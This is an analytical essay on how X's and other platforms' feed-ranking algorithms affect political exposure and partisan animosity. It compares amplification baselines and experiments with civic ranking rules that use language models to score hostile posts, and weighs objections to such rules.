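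Four researchers who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) all considered the experiment rigorous, but they were more cautious about what it implies for other settings. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in this setting was more conservative content. The change in attitudes might then be a by-product of competition for attention. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid similarly suggested that more radical voices fill the space left by traditional media, and that the politics of those voices could differ from country to country.

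If Quattrociocchi is right, X's ranking rule in 2023 could have been neutral between the parties in aim, though it clearly wasn't neutral in effect. The experiment can't settle this because it measured feeds and opinions, not intentions. Older data gives Quattrociocchi's view some support, however, since Twitter's ranking already seemed to favour the right before Musk bought the company.

### Amplified relative to what?

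That older evidence comes from *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021). When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. By 2020 this control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. The researchers, several of whom worked for Twitter, compared the control group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed.

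They defined the amplification of a set of tweets as

amplification = (reach in the ranked group ÷ reach in the chronological group − 1) × 100%

Reach is the number of people who saw at least one of the tweets, adjusted for the size of each group. If 100 people in every 10,000 see a party's tweets in the chronological feed and 250 see them in the ranked feed, the amplification is 150%. Amplification is defined relative to the chronological feed, so it can't be calculated without a comparison feed.

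Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of them, Twitter's ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

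By this measure, every major party gained from ranking. Ranking multiplied the Canadian Liberals' reach by 1.43, but it multiplied the Conservatives' by 2.67, so the Liberals' reach relative to the Conservatives' fell by 46%. The Liberals could therefore fairly complain that ranking put them at a disadvantage, even though it increased their reach.

The result also depends on whether one looks at parties or politicians. Huszár and colleagues found no significant relationship between an individual politician's amplification and their party. This is consistent with the party totals because politicians' audiences overlap, so ranking can amplify every politician equally and still favour one party. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and in the chronological feed both politicians in each party reach the same ten people. Ranking then doubles every politician's audience to twenty. If one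 party's politicians still share a single audience, the party reaches twenty people, an amplification of 100%. If the other party's politicians now reach separate audiences, their party reaches forty, an amplification of 300%.

To study news, the researchers also had to classify outlets by political leaning, and they used two sets of ratings. With the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets marginally more than left-wing ones. With the Ad Fontes Media ratings, partisan left outlets had distinctly low amplification, at 10.5%, and the other categories differed less. Huszár and colleagues declined to say which ratings were better.

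Even Twitter's control group still received algorithmic suggestions about whom to follow, as well as personalised search results and notifications. As in the Meta experiments, its members also saw posts shared by people who had the ranked feed, so the figures probably understate the effect of ranking.

The control group had one advantage over most later baselines because its members had never used the ranked home feed. Audits that compare the two feeds of the same person, as Milli and colleagues did, use follow lists that the algorithm may have already shaped. The X experiment suggests how much this could matter. An increase of 9.0 points, or 60%, implies that posts from conservative accounts rose from about 15% of a chronological feed to 24%. If the same user's algorithmic feed also contained 24%, the algorithm would have amplified conservative accounts by 60% relative to the chronological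 feed the user would have had without it. An auditor who compared the algorithmic feed with the user's current chronological feed would find no amplification and might call the algorithm neutral.

### Other baselines and newer audits

An auditor can also look only at accounts that users already follow. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts by 21.8% for far-left participants who followed them. The amplification was smaller for accounts whose politics were further from the participants' own. This group had only 51 people, so the estimate is rough. But in this comparison, the algorithm seems to show left-wing users more posts from their own side rather than favor the right in general.

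Epstein and colleagues compared the posts X amplified with users' own stated values. Epstein told 404 Media that the mismatch might be larger for Democrats because X has more right-wing content, or because Democrats engage more often with posts they disagree with. The team has also built a browser extension that reranks feeds by users' stated values, which could serve as another comparison feed. That feed would not be clearly better, because Epstein warns that it could end up echoing people's tastes, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

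A newer audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), ran 1,120 X accounts for 24 days from election day in November 2024. A language model controlled each account as one of 14 invented personas and read both feeds every day. The table shows how common each type of post was in the chronological feed, and how much more or less common it was in the algorithmic one.

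| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both groups of accounts, so personal taste is unlikely to explain it. The accounts could like posts, follow authors and read replies, but they never replied, so a habit of arguing with opponents, Epstein's second suggestion, can't directly explain why the left-leaning accounts saw so much more toxic content. However, X may have predicted their behaviour from that of similar human users.

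A language model is an imperfect stand-in for a person, and X may treat brand-new accounts differently from established ones. Morosini and colleagues also note that only the algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Their figures therefore measure the total effect of switching feeds and don't isolate the effect of ranking.

Right-leaning posts were more than twice as common as left-leaning ones in this audit's chronological feed, whereas the chronological feeds of the human participants in 2023 had about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The election result, the mix of personas and different ways of labelling posts could all have contributed to the difference. The artificial users had also chosen their first accounts to follow from a page of X's suggestions. If those suggestions leaned to the right, the baseline already included part of X's influence,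 and the 23.3% understates that influence.

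## Ranking feeds to reduce partisan animosity

Switching people between engagement ranking and chronological order left affective polarization almost unchanged on Facebook, Instagram and X. Neither rule was designed to reduce it, so other experiments have tested rankings that were designed for that purpose. These score posts for hostility, or for constructive qualities such as compassion, and reorder the feed by those scores.

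### From a survey measure to a ranking rule

A platform can count likes, but it can't directly observe whether a post makes readers more hostile to the other party. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, proposed using measures that social scientists had already developed and tested. They call the result a societal objective function, and they build one in five steps:

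1. Choose an established measure of something that matters to society.
2. Write a codebook, which is a set of instructions for rating posts on that measure.
3. Have people rate some posts by hand, and test whether a feed reranked with their ratings has the intended effect.
4. Give the same instructions to a language model and compare its ratings with the human ones.
5. Rerank the feed with the model's ratings and test the effect again.

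Jia and colleagues took their measure from Voelkel and colleagues, who had tested 25 ways of strengthening democratic attitudes among 32,059 Americans. The measure covers eight attitudes, known in later work as antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA). The table defines each attitude and shows what raises a post's rating for it.

| Attitude | Meaning | What raises a post's rating |
|---|---|---|
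| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | Partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | Support for such practices; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other party's supporters | Support for violence; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
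| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic practices to elect one's own side | Support for such candidates; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
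| Social distance | Reluctance to have contact with the other party's supporters | Terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; events that damage communities |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other party's view | One-sided facts or a political stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration |

Each post gets a rating from 1 to 3 for each of the eight attitudes, so its total lies between 8 and 24. The simplest version of the rule puts the posts with the highest totals at the bottom of the feed.

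### Choices inside the score

Voelkel and colleagues measured people's attitudes by asking, for example, whether the respondent's own party should refuse to accept the results of elections it loses. A post has no attitudes, so Jia and colleagues rated how far each post would *promote* an attitude in its audience. The raters predicted this effect without observing any readers, by looking for features of the text that seemed likely to produce it.

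Some of those features did not come from the survey. Jia and colleagues added "emotion or exaggeration" while drafting the codebook, and it appears in all eight rows of the table. Under the written instructions, an exaggerated insult aimed at the other party gets the top rating for partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust. It also gets a 2 for undemocratic practices and partisan violence, even if it supports neither. An emotional appeal about abortion that insults nobody would get at least a 2 on six of the eight attitudes.

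The total also gives every attitude equal weight, so support for violence counts the same as distrust of people in general. Someone had to choose that weighting, just as someone at X had to decide how much a reply counts relative to a like.

The score can still be useful. Insults and exaggeration may well be what makes people dislike the other side, and Jia and colleagues say they expect others to refine the codebook. But a platform that borrows a measure from published research still has to decide what its ranking rule should penalise. If it adopted this score, it would demote heated political speech in general, of which antidemocratic speech is a small part. Whether it should do that is a separate question, as is whether the score treats both parties evenly.

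### Checking the model against people

Two of the researchers rated 405 political posts from public Facebook pages. Their total scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They used about half of the posts to refine their instructions for GPT-4 and kept the other 200 for a test.

On those 200 posts, the order that GPT-4's totals produced had a correlation of 0.75 with the order from the human totals. For ranking purposes that is fairly good. Agreement on individual attitudes varied much more:

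| Attitude | Agreement between GPT-4 and human raters (α) |
|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.81 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.73 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 0.69 |
| Social distance | 0.69 |
| Social distrust | 0.61 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 0.51 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.32 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | −0.09 |

The last two were so rare that the human raters gave 99% of the test posts a 1 for each. With only about two exceptions in 200 posts, it is hard to test whether a model can find them. GPT-4's ratings for undemocratic candidates were correct 97.5% of the time, but a program that always answered 1 would have been correct 99% of the time.

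The instructions may partly explain why GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed about undemocratic practices. They require a rating of 2 for any post with name-calling or exaggeration, and many more than two of the test posts must have contained one or the other. GPT-4's rating differed from the humans' on 27.5% of posts, as one would expect if GPT-4 followed the instructions literally and the humans did not.

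Human raters gave nearly every post the same rating on these two attitudes, so they barely affected the overall ranking. The good overall agreement therefore mostly reflects success at spotting ordinary hostility, although these two attitudes are arguably the most serious items on the list. GPT-4 is now an old model. Current models would probably be better at finding rare cases, but they can't resolve conflicts between the written rule and the judgments of the people who wrote it.

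### Seven groups and one surprising tie

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues tested the hand-rated version on 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans. They randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of a mock feed called PolitiFeed or to a group that saw no feed. People with a feed read 60 real political posts, which took about seven minutes on average. Everyone then rated both parties on a feeling thermometer. The researchers measured animosity as 100 minus the rating of the opposing party.

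The differences in the table adjust for which party people supported, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the averages.

| Feed | Average animosity | Difference from engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | 70.1 | −8.07 |
| Downranking of high-scoring posts | 73.3 | −4.97 |
| Chronological | 73.6 | −4.82 |
| High-scoring posts replaced | 74.4 | −4.48 |
| High-scoring posts blurred, with a warning | 75.0 | −3.21 (not significant) |
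| Balanced between liberal and conservative posts | 77.5 | −0.95 (not significant) |
| Engagement | 78.7 | – |

Downranking and chronological order each reduced animosity by about five degrees compared with the engagement feed. The estimated difference between them was 0.17 degrees, with a p-value of 0.94. This means that if the two feeds had the same effect, there would be a 94% chance of seeing a difference at least this large, so the result is no evidence that their effects differ.

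That doesn't prove the two feeds are equally good. The margin of error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4.7 degrees in favour of downranking to 4.4 degrees in favour of chronological order, so a fairly large advantage for either could have gone undetected.

Before collecting data, Jia and colleagues predicted that their three civic feeds would reduce animosity compared with both the engagement feed and the chronological feed. They describe this prediction as "mostly supported", which seems generous because two of the three feeds beat the engagement feed but none measurably beat the chronological feed.

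The five researchers also used the chronological feed as their control condition and described such feeds as "free from algorithmic curation". Four of them had signed the commentary by Bernstein and colleagues, whose shorter version denies that any feed is neutral. The two positions are compatible, because a control only has to be a fixed point of comparison. Compared with the chronological feed, the civic feeds had no detectable effect on animosity.

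Jia and colleagues acknowledge this among the study's limitations. They write that engagement ranking may pose the greatest risk and that platforms might consider chronological order. They add that a platform may still prefer a civic objective because it lets the company keep control over what the feed promotes. This argument could persuade a company, but it gives users little reason to prefer the civic feed.

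PolitiFeed was an unusually favourable setting for newest-first order, which helps explain why it did so well. All the posts came from one fixed collection, so nobody could fill the feed by posting constantly, and the follow lists and reposts that shape real chronological feeds played no part. A post's date probably had little to do with how hostile it was. The "engagement" feed put the posts with the most likes, comments, shares and other reactions first, without predicting anything about individual users. If the most popular posts were also the angriest, much of the benefit of newest-first order may have come from no longer putting them at the top.

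The evidence against the engagement feed is also weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. Jia and colleagues say they corrected for making many comparisons, but their p-value of 0.02 for downranking matches the uncorrected value calculated from their estimate and standard error. There are 21 possible pairs of groups, and a strict correction for all of them would require a p-value below about 0.0024. Only two comparisons meet that threshold, and both involve the people who saw no feed. The downranking result would also fail a milder correction for only the predicted comparisons.

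A second experiment also found less animosity with downranking than with engagement ranking, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference. In June 2023 the researchers assigned 558 new participants to the engagement feed, the hand-rated downranking feed or a downranking feed based on GPT-4's ratings. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the hand-rated feed and 69.3 with the GPT-4 feed. The similar results for the two downranking feeds show that GPT-4's ratings can replace human ones in this setting. The second experiment had no chronological group, so it couldn't test the tie again.

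Other results from the first experiment support using a civic objective. People spent no less time on the downranking feed than on the engagement feed. Democrats were more satisfied with the downranking feed, and Republicans were about equally satisfied with both. Warnings made people feel that the platform threatened free expression, but downranking did not, perhaps because readers can't see that a post has moved. However, none of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, one of the eight attitudes in the score.

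### What "works" means without a neutral baseline

The benefit of a civic rule is the difference between two feeds:

benefit = average animosity with the baseline − average animosity with the civic rule

The same downranking feed can therefore have several different benefits at once:

| Baseline | Estimated benefit of downranking | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement feed | 4.97 degrees | 0.02 |
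| Chronological feed | 0.17 degrees | 0.94 |
| No feed | −3.02 degrees | 0.19 |

The negative number in the last row means that people who saw the downranking feed had more animosity than those who saw no feed. That difference is not statistically significant, and neither is the similar one between the chronological feed and no feed. But people who saw the engagement feed were 8.07 degrees more hostile than those who saw none, the clearest result in the experiment. By these estimates, downranking and chronological order each removed roughly three-fifths of the animosity that the engagement feed added.

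Suppose downranking moves the partisan attack in the earlier four-post example to the bottom of the feed. The attack falls from first place to last in the feed ranked with the first set of engagement weights, but the chronological feed stays the same because the attack was already last.

"The civic feed reduces animosity" is therefore incomplete without a baseline, as is "the algorithm amplifies conservatives". The right baseline depends on what would happen otherwise, so choosing one doesn't require deciding which feed is neutral. A company that will keep engagement ranking unless it adopts a civic objective needs the first row. A legislator deciding whether to require chronological feeds needs the second, and someone deciding whether to open the app at all needs the third.

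This helps supporters of civic objectives less than it might seem. If no feed is neutral, critics can't treat chronological order as a feed's natural state. But it is still an option, and in this experiment it achieved the same measured benefit without anyone having to judge what posts say. People who don't want feeds ranked by content could reasonably choose it for that reason. To answer them, supporters of civic ranking need evidence that civic ranking does better than chronological order on real platforms.

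### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues applied the method, previously tested on a mock feed, to people's own feeds on X. The final version of their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025. Their 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. For the first three days, the researchers only observed.

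Whenever a participant opened the "For You" tab, a browser extension intercepted the posts that X had selected, usually about 35 at a time. One model picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 then identified which of the eight AAPA factors each one expressed. A post counted as AAPA if it expressed at least four.

The four-factor threshold was also a choice, and it is easier to reach than it may sound. The researchers found that partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tend to appear together. A post with these four factors qualifies even if it doesn't support violence, election denial or anything else that is antidemocratic in the ordinary sense. Before the intervention, AAPA posts made up about a third of the political posts that participants saw and 10.6% of everything they saw.

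The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with a control group whose feed kept X's order. In the first, they moved each AAPA post down by its position multiplied by its number of factors and then by ten. A post in third place with four factors would drop 120 places, which is more posts than most participants saw in a day. Chenyan Jia, who worked on both this study and the PolitiFeed one, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything", explaining that removal might raise concerns about censorship. People could still scroll down to the posts, but exposure to AAPA posts fell by 91.2% compared with the control group, so in practice downranking came close to removal.

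In the second experiment, the researchers inserted AAPA posts that X had recently shown to other participants with the same political leaning. This increased exposure by 23.1%.

| Change to the feed | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AAPA posts moved down | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| AAPA posts added | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

These figures come from a survey on the day after the experiment. Short surveys in the feed showed a slightly larger benefit, 3.24 degrees, from moving posts down. People also reported less anger and sadness in those surveys, but this change had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers detected no difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans.

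Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But the two experiments support each other, because chance would be unlikely to push the results in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Only about a quarter of participants noticed any effect on their experience of X, and they guessed wrong about what had changed, which means few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

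Piccardi and colleagues singled out hostile posts, and their study is the best evidence that such posts affect how people on a real platform feel about the other party. Meta's experiments found no such effect, but they changed more of the feed without singling out hostile posts.

Their suggestion that a platform could adopt the rule with little loss of engagement is less well supported. In the 2024 preprint they report no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. But people whose AAPA posts were moved down liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. Those rates are about 16% and 38% lower, which a platform would notice if the differences were real, but the experiment was too small to show whether they were.

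It also had no chronological group. Its baseline was X's own ranking, so it can't show whether AAPA downranking would beat newest-first order.

### Five rules on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The researchers held a competition for new ranking rules. A panel of academics judged the entries, and the researchers tested three of them alongside two rules of their own. A browser extension applied the rules on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. A control group saw the platforms' default rankings with the same short delay as the re-ranked feeds.

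Unlike Piccardi and colleagues, the Challenge researchers mostly tried to show people more of something good:

- **Uprank bridging** moved posts and comments up if they scored well on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank bridging, downrank toxic** also moved insults, identity attacks and moral outrage down.
- **Challenging stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
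- **Diverse approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- **Add news** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings.

These rules reflect different ideas of what a good feed is. The first two re-sorted the posts the platform had supplied, so engagement ranking still decided which posts were available. The other three added posts from elsewhere, which required someone to draw up a list of acceptable sources.

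The researchers measured polarization with an index that combined thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five rules, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant but tiny change.

The table gives the effects of each rule separately. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Rule | Polarization (standard deviations) | Quality of user experience (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
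|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

All five estimates for polarization are negative, though only two are clearly different from zero. The two bridging rules did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that moving toxic posts down is what matters. Google Jigsaw, whose classifiers the two bridging rules used, paid for part of that work.

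Stray and colleagues measured user experience by asking people whether they had recently had a meaningful connection or learned something useful on each platform, and whether they had seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. The measure fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall. Adding news reduced polarization the most, but it also worsened people's experience the most and didn't improve their knowledge of the news. The researchers suggest that negative news may upset people and that inserted posts may crowd out ones they value. Only the rule that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarization without detectably worsening user experience.

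The effects on time spent were mixed. Stray and colleagues report an overall loss of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and a gain of 0.32 on X. These figures probably don't describe all five rules, because they almost match the supplement's figures for the two bridging rules alone and don't fit the separate results for the other three. For the bridging rules, they amount to about 7% less time on Facebook and 11% more on X. Diverse approval instead reduced time on X, with no significant change on Facebook.

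Pursuing a civic objective therefore doesn't have to reduce the time users spend on a platform, but whether it does seems to depend on both the rule and the platform. The increases on X suggest that its ranking was not maximizing the time users spent there. The experiment covered only computers, though, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

The study is also limited because only 3,739 people completed the final survey in January 2025, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that the rules affected who dropped out. They also found no significant effect on empathy between the parties, support for political violence or well-being.

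### Comparing the experiments

The estimates get smaller as the experiments get longer and closer to normal use. The periods in the table run from the start of each intervention to the final survey. In the Challenge, they ranged from three to four and a half months because three of the rules started in October, and even later on Facebook.

| Experiment | Baseline | Time before final survey | Effect |
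|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, downranking | Mock feed ranked by popularity | Minutes | 4.97 degrees less animosity |
| Jia and colleagues, downranking | Mock chronological feed | Minutes | No measurable difference |
| Piccardi and colleagues, downranking | X's "For You" feed | One week | 2.11 degrees more warmth towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues, five rules together | Default feeds on three platforms | Three to four and a half months | 1.5 degrees less difference between ratings of the two parties |

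One explanation is that the effects fade. Another is that non-political posts dilute them. PolitiFeed contained only politics, while politics made up about a third of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X. The rules also differed, and the experiments can't separate these explanations.

The 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues report is a change in the gap between ratings of the two parties, while the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. Stray and colleagues nevertheless describe the two results as similar. In the Challenge, about half of the change in the index seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party. If the thermometer ratings followed the same pattern, warmth towards the other party rose by less than one degree. The change in the gap was also not quite significant (p < 0.1), though the change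 in the full index was.

Piccardi and colleagues equate their effect to about three years of rising polarization in the United States, and Stray and colleagues equate theirs to about two and a half. These comparisons give a sense of scale, but they could mislead people into thinking that a new ranking rule would undo three years of polarization. National trends persist, whereas neither team tested whether its effect would last after the feed went back to normal. Stray and colleagues reply that it wouldn't need to, because a platform could leave the new rule in place indefinitely. They also expect a larger effect if a whole platform adopted a new rule and writers adapted to it, but nobody can test that with a browser extension on a few thousand computers.

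Neither field experiment included a chronological group, so outside the laboratory civic rules can be compared with chronological order only indirectly. In Meta's 2020 experiment, the confidence interval for the chronological feed's effect on affective polarization on Facebook ran from −0.03 to 0.03 standard deviations. The Challenge's reduction of 0.027 falls just inside that range. A chronological feed could therefore have had an effect as large as the average civic rule in the Challenge, and Meta's researchers might not have detected it.

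The effect on X was probably larger. If people's ratings varied about as much as in the PolitiFeed experiment, where the standard deviation was 22 degrees, the 2.11-degree effect is nearly 0.1 standard deviations, well outside the range for Facebook's chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in affective polarization when they moved people between X's two tabs. These results give some reason to think that demoting hostile posts reduces partisan animosity more than newest-first order does, although the two tied in the mock feed.

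But the comparison spans different years, platforms, samples and survey questions, and the lower end of Piccardi and colleagues' interval is only 0.15 degrees. A direct test would randomly assign people on the same platform to its default ranking, a chronological feed or a civic rule, and measure all three groups the same way. It would also need a larger sample than Piccardi and colleagues had, because a sample of that size could easily miss a difference of one or two degrees between the chronological feed and the civic rule.

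## Which objections to civic objectives survive

Even a large experiment of that kind could show how well a civic rule works but not whether a platform ought to use one. People may accept that a rule reduces animosity and still object that it isn't neutral, that it judges what people say, that it manipulates their feelings, that it burdens one party more than the other, or that less animosity isn't always better. Step 4 of the no-neutral-baseline argument directly answers only the objection about neutrality, although supporters of civic ranking sometimes use similar reasoning against the others.

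### "It is not neutral"

Suppose a platform ranks posts by predicted likes and replies, and a manager rejects a hostility score because the feed should stay neutral. Step 4 is a good reply to this manager, because the company already chose which reactions to count and how much each one matters, so it has no neutral feed to protect. Some platforms also say what they want their feeds to be like. Bernstein and colleagues mention TikTok's wish to be "the last happy corner of the internet", which can imply showing less politics, and Meta's statement that amplifying political content was not a goal for Threads. Anyone who accepts those choices needs a better reason to reject a hostility score than that somebody chose it.

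But the reply shows only that both rules have the same fault. If two opposing witnesses in a trial both have a financial stake in the outcome, neither side can dismiss the other's witness for that reason alone, but that doesn't make either witness's testimony true. The size of the stake also matters, since a witness who stands to gain $1 million is less trustworthy than one who stands to gain $10. Similarly, a critic can say that a civic rule is *less* neutral than the existing one. If that means the civic rule depends more on what posts say, the complaint supports chronological order more than engagement ranking.

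A civic objective also needs its own evidence, because a well-meant rule can backfire. Bernstein and colleagues cite Facebook's attempt to encourage conversations between friends, which ended up spreading more misinformation. They also describe "institutional inversion", in which institutions built on a popular value end up discouraging people from acting on it. For example, Protestant communities historically disapproved of debt, yet households in Protestant cultures now carry the highest debts.

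A defender of the existing rule could therefore say that people at least know its faults. This is a reason to introduce a civic rule gradually, since a trial on a few thousand people may miss effects that appear when everyone has the new rule. Jia and colleagues recommend that companies test hand-rated feeds on real users before automating anything. The risk of missing such effects doesn't justify keeping engagement ranking forever, and the existing rule isn't very settled anyway, since X often changes its weights.

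### "It judges what people say"

A chronological feed doesn't need anyone to decide whether a post is hostile. Someone who posts at noon knows where the post will appear in followers' feeds, and anybody can check the order from the timestamps. These are the best reasons to prefer chronological order to a civic rule, and they hold even though a chronological feed also benefits frequent posters.

Bernstein and colleagues note that American legal precedent treats discouraging speech as far more harmful to society than allowing most distasteful speech. The First Amendment restricts governments, not platforms, but the same worry applies to feeds because people who expect a model to bury an angry post may not write it. Bernstein and colleagues also accept that demoting probable disinformation may mean demoting posts that part of the population trusts and wants.

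Jia and colleagues acknowledge that ranking feeds inherently poses risks to freedom of expression, but reply that their method shares this limitation with all other ranking because no platform can show every post. That is true, but the reason for leaving a post out matters. A newspaper editor who rejects a letter as too angry has judged it in a way that an editor who has run out of space hasn't. The fact that every feed hides some posts doesn't answer people who object to that kind of judgment.

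Judging posts by their content also introduces errors that sorting by time avoids. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues removed a "nuance" classifier from their two bridging rules because it had mostly learned to recognise long comments. They also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation, which flagged too many constructive comments. The final rules left photos and videos without captions in place, so a hostile picture could keep its position while the same insult in words moved down.

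Writers also cannot easily predict how a model will classify their posts. In their experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight seconds to classify whether a post expressed each factor. If no answer came in time, their system recorded the factor as absent, so a slow server could keep a post from being demoted. This was a sensible way to avoid delays in an experiment, but a platform could use a better method.

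Differences between models would be harder to remove. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) asked four models whether 200 statements about immigration were positive, negative or neutral. They ran each model ten times with its randomness setting at zero. Agreement between GPT-3.5 Turbo's own runs averaged 0.78, where 1 is perfect, while the two Llama models were almost completely consistent. But agreement between the four models averaged only about 0.61. Newer models may agree more, but a platform that replaces its rating model could still change which posts it demotes, even if its written policy stays the same.

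Another defence of chronological order is that it reflects whom users chose to follow. The X experiment showed that earlier recommendations influence those choices, which weakens this defence but doesn't defeat it. A supporter of civic ranking might add that demoting hostile posts doesn't clearly go against what users want. Before the intervention, participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study liked 4.6% of the AAPA posts they saw and 5.23% of other political posts. However, they liked AAPA posts slightly more often than non-political ones, and likes are a poor guide to what people want to read.

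Engagement ranking has few of these advantages. Its models may use the content of posts, its weights change without much notice, and outsiders can't check a personalised score from the feed alone. Its defenders can still say that it doesn't single out *political* hostility for disapproval. That difference is real but smaller, particularly on a platform that already penalises posts that fish for replies.

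Most users would presumably accept a scam filter, which has to judge what posts say. Someone who accepts that filter can't reject a hostility score just because it judges content. They can still object that people agree much more about what counts as a scam than about what counts as unfair hostility. The objection to judging content therefore survives as a reason to keep such judgments few and easy to check, but not to rule them all out.

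### "It manipulates people's feelings"

One platform could demote hostile posts because its users find them unpleasant, and another because it wants users to feel warmer towards the other party. The difference in aim may matter even though the two platforms might show identical feeds.

It would matter once the platforms saw new evidence, though. If a test showed that demoting hostile posts made feeds more pleasant but left thermometer ratings unchanged, the first platform would keep the rule and the second would have a reason to drop it. If hiding accurate reports of corruption in the other party raised the ratings by three degrees, the first platform would have no reason to hide them, but the second would, unless it also cared about informing people. A feeling thermometer can't distinguish people who understand their opponents better from people who have heard less bad news about them.

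This is why aiming to change an attitude is more worrying than foreseeing that it will change. Even if a platform knows that its engagement ranking makes users more hostile, it doesn't choose posts for that effect, so it has no reason to look for more effective ways of producing hostility. A civic platform can reduce the danger by limiting its methods. For example, it might demote insults but never demote accurate reporting because of its effect on the ratings.

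Whether users know and agree also matters. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues was acceptable because participants gave informed consent, installed the extension themselves, earned $20 for finishing and could leave at any time. A platform that introduced the same rule for everyone would have no comparable agreement, since few people read terms of service and leaving may mean losing touch with friends. Piccardi and colleagues defend their experiment partly by saying that platforms such as X "already intervene in people's feeds" and that their own work adds no extra risks. This resembles the no-neutral-baseline argument, but it isn't what made the experiment acceptable.

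Even the participants didn't know exactly what they had agreed to, because the researchers gave them only essential information about the purpose of the study. People who know what an experiment is testing may change their answers. The extension moved an average of 85 posts a day (median 22) for each person in the downranking group. Chenyan Jia says in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that users "can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". Unnoticeable reranking is useful in an experiment, but someone worried about manipulation would dislike it in a permanent feature. Jia hopes the research will help people understand how feeds influence them and gain some control over their own.

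Disclosure might weaken or even reverse the effect. In the PolitiFeed experiment, Jia and colleagues report a "backfire effect" among conservatives, who tended to show more animosity after using the feed with warnings on high-scoring posts than after using the engagement feed. A warning on every hostile post is much more intrusive than a sentence in the settings menu, so this result doesn't show that an openly announced ranking rule would fail. The field experiments don't test this either, because they didn't compare people who knew the rule with people who didn't.

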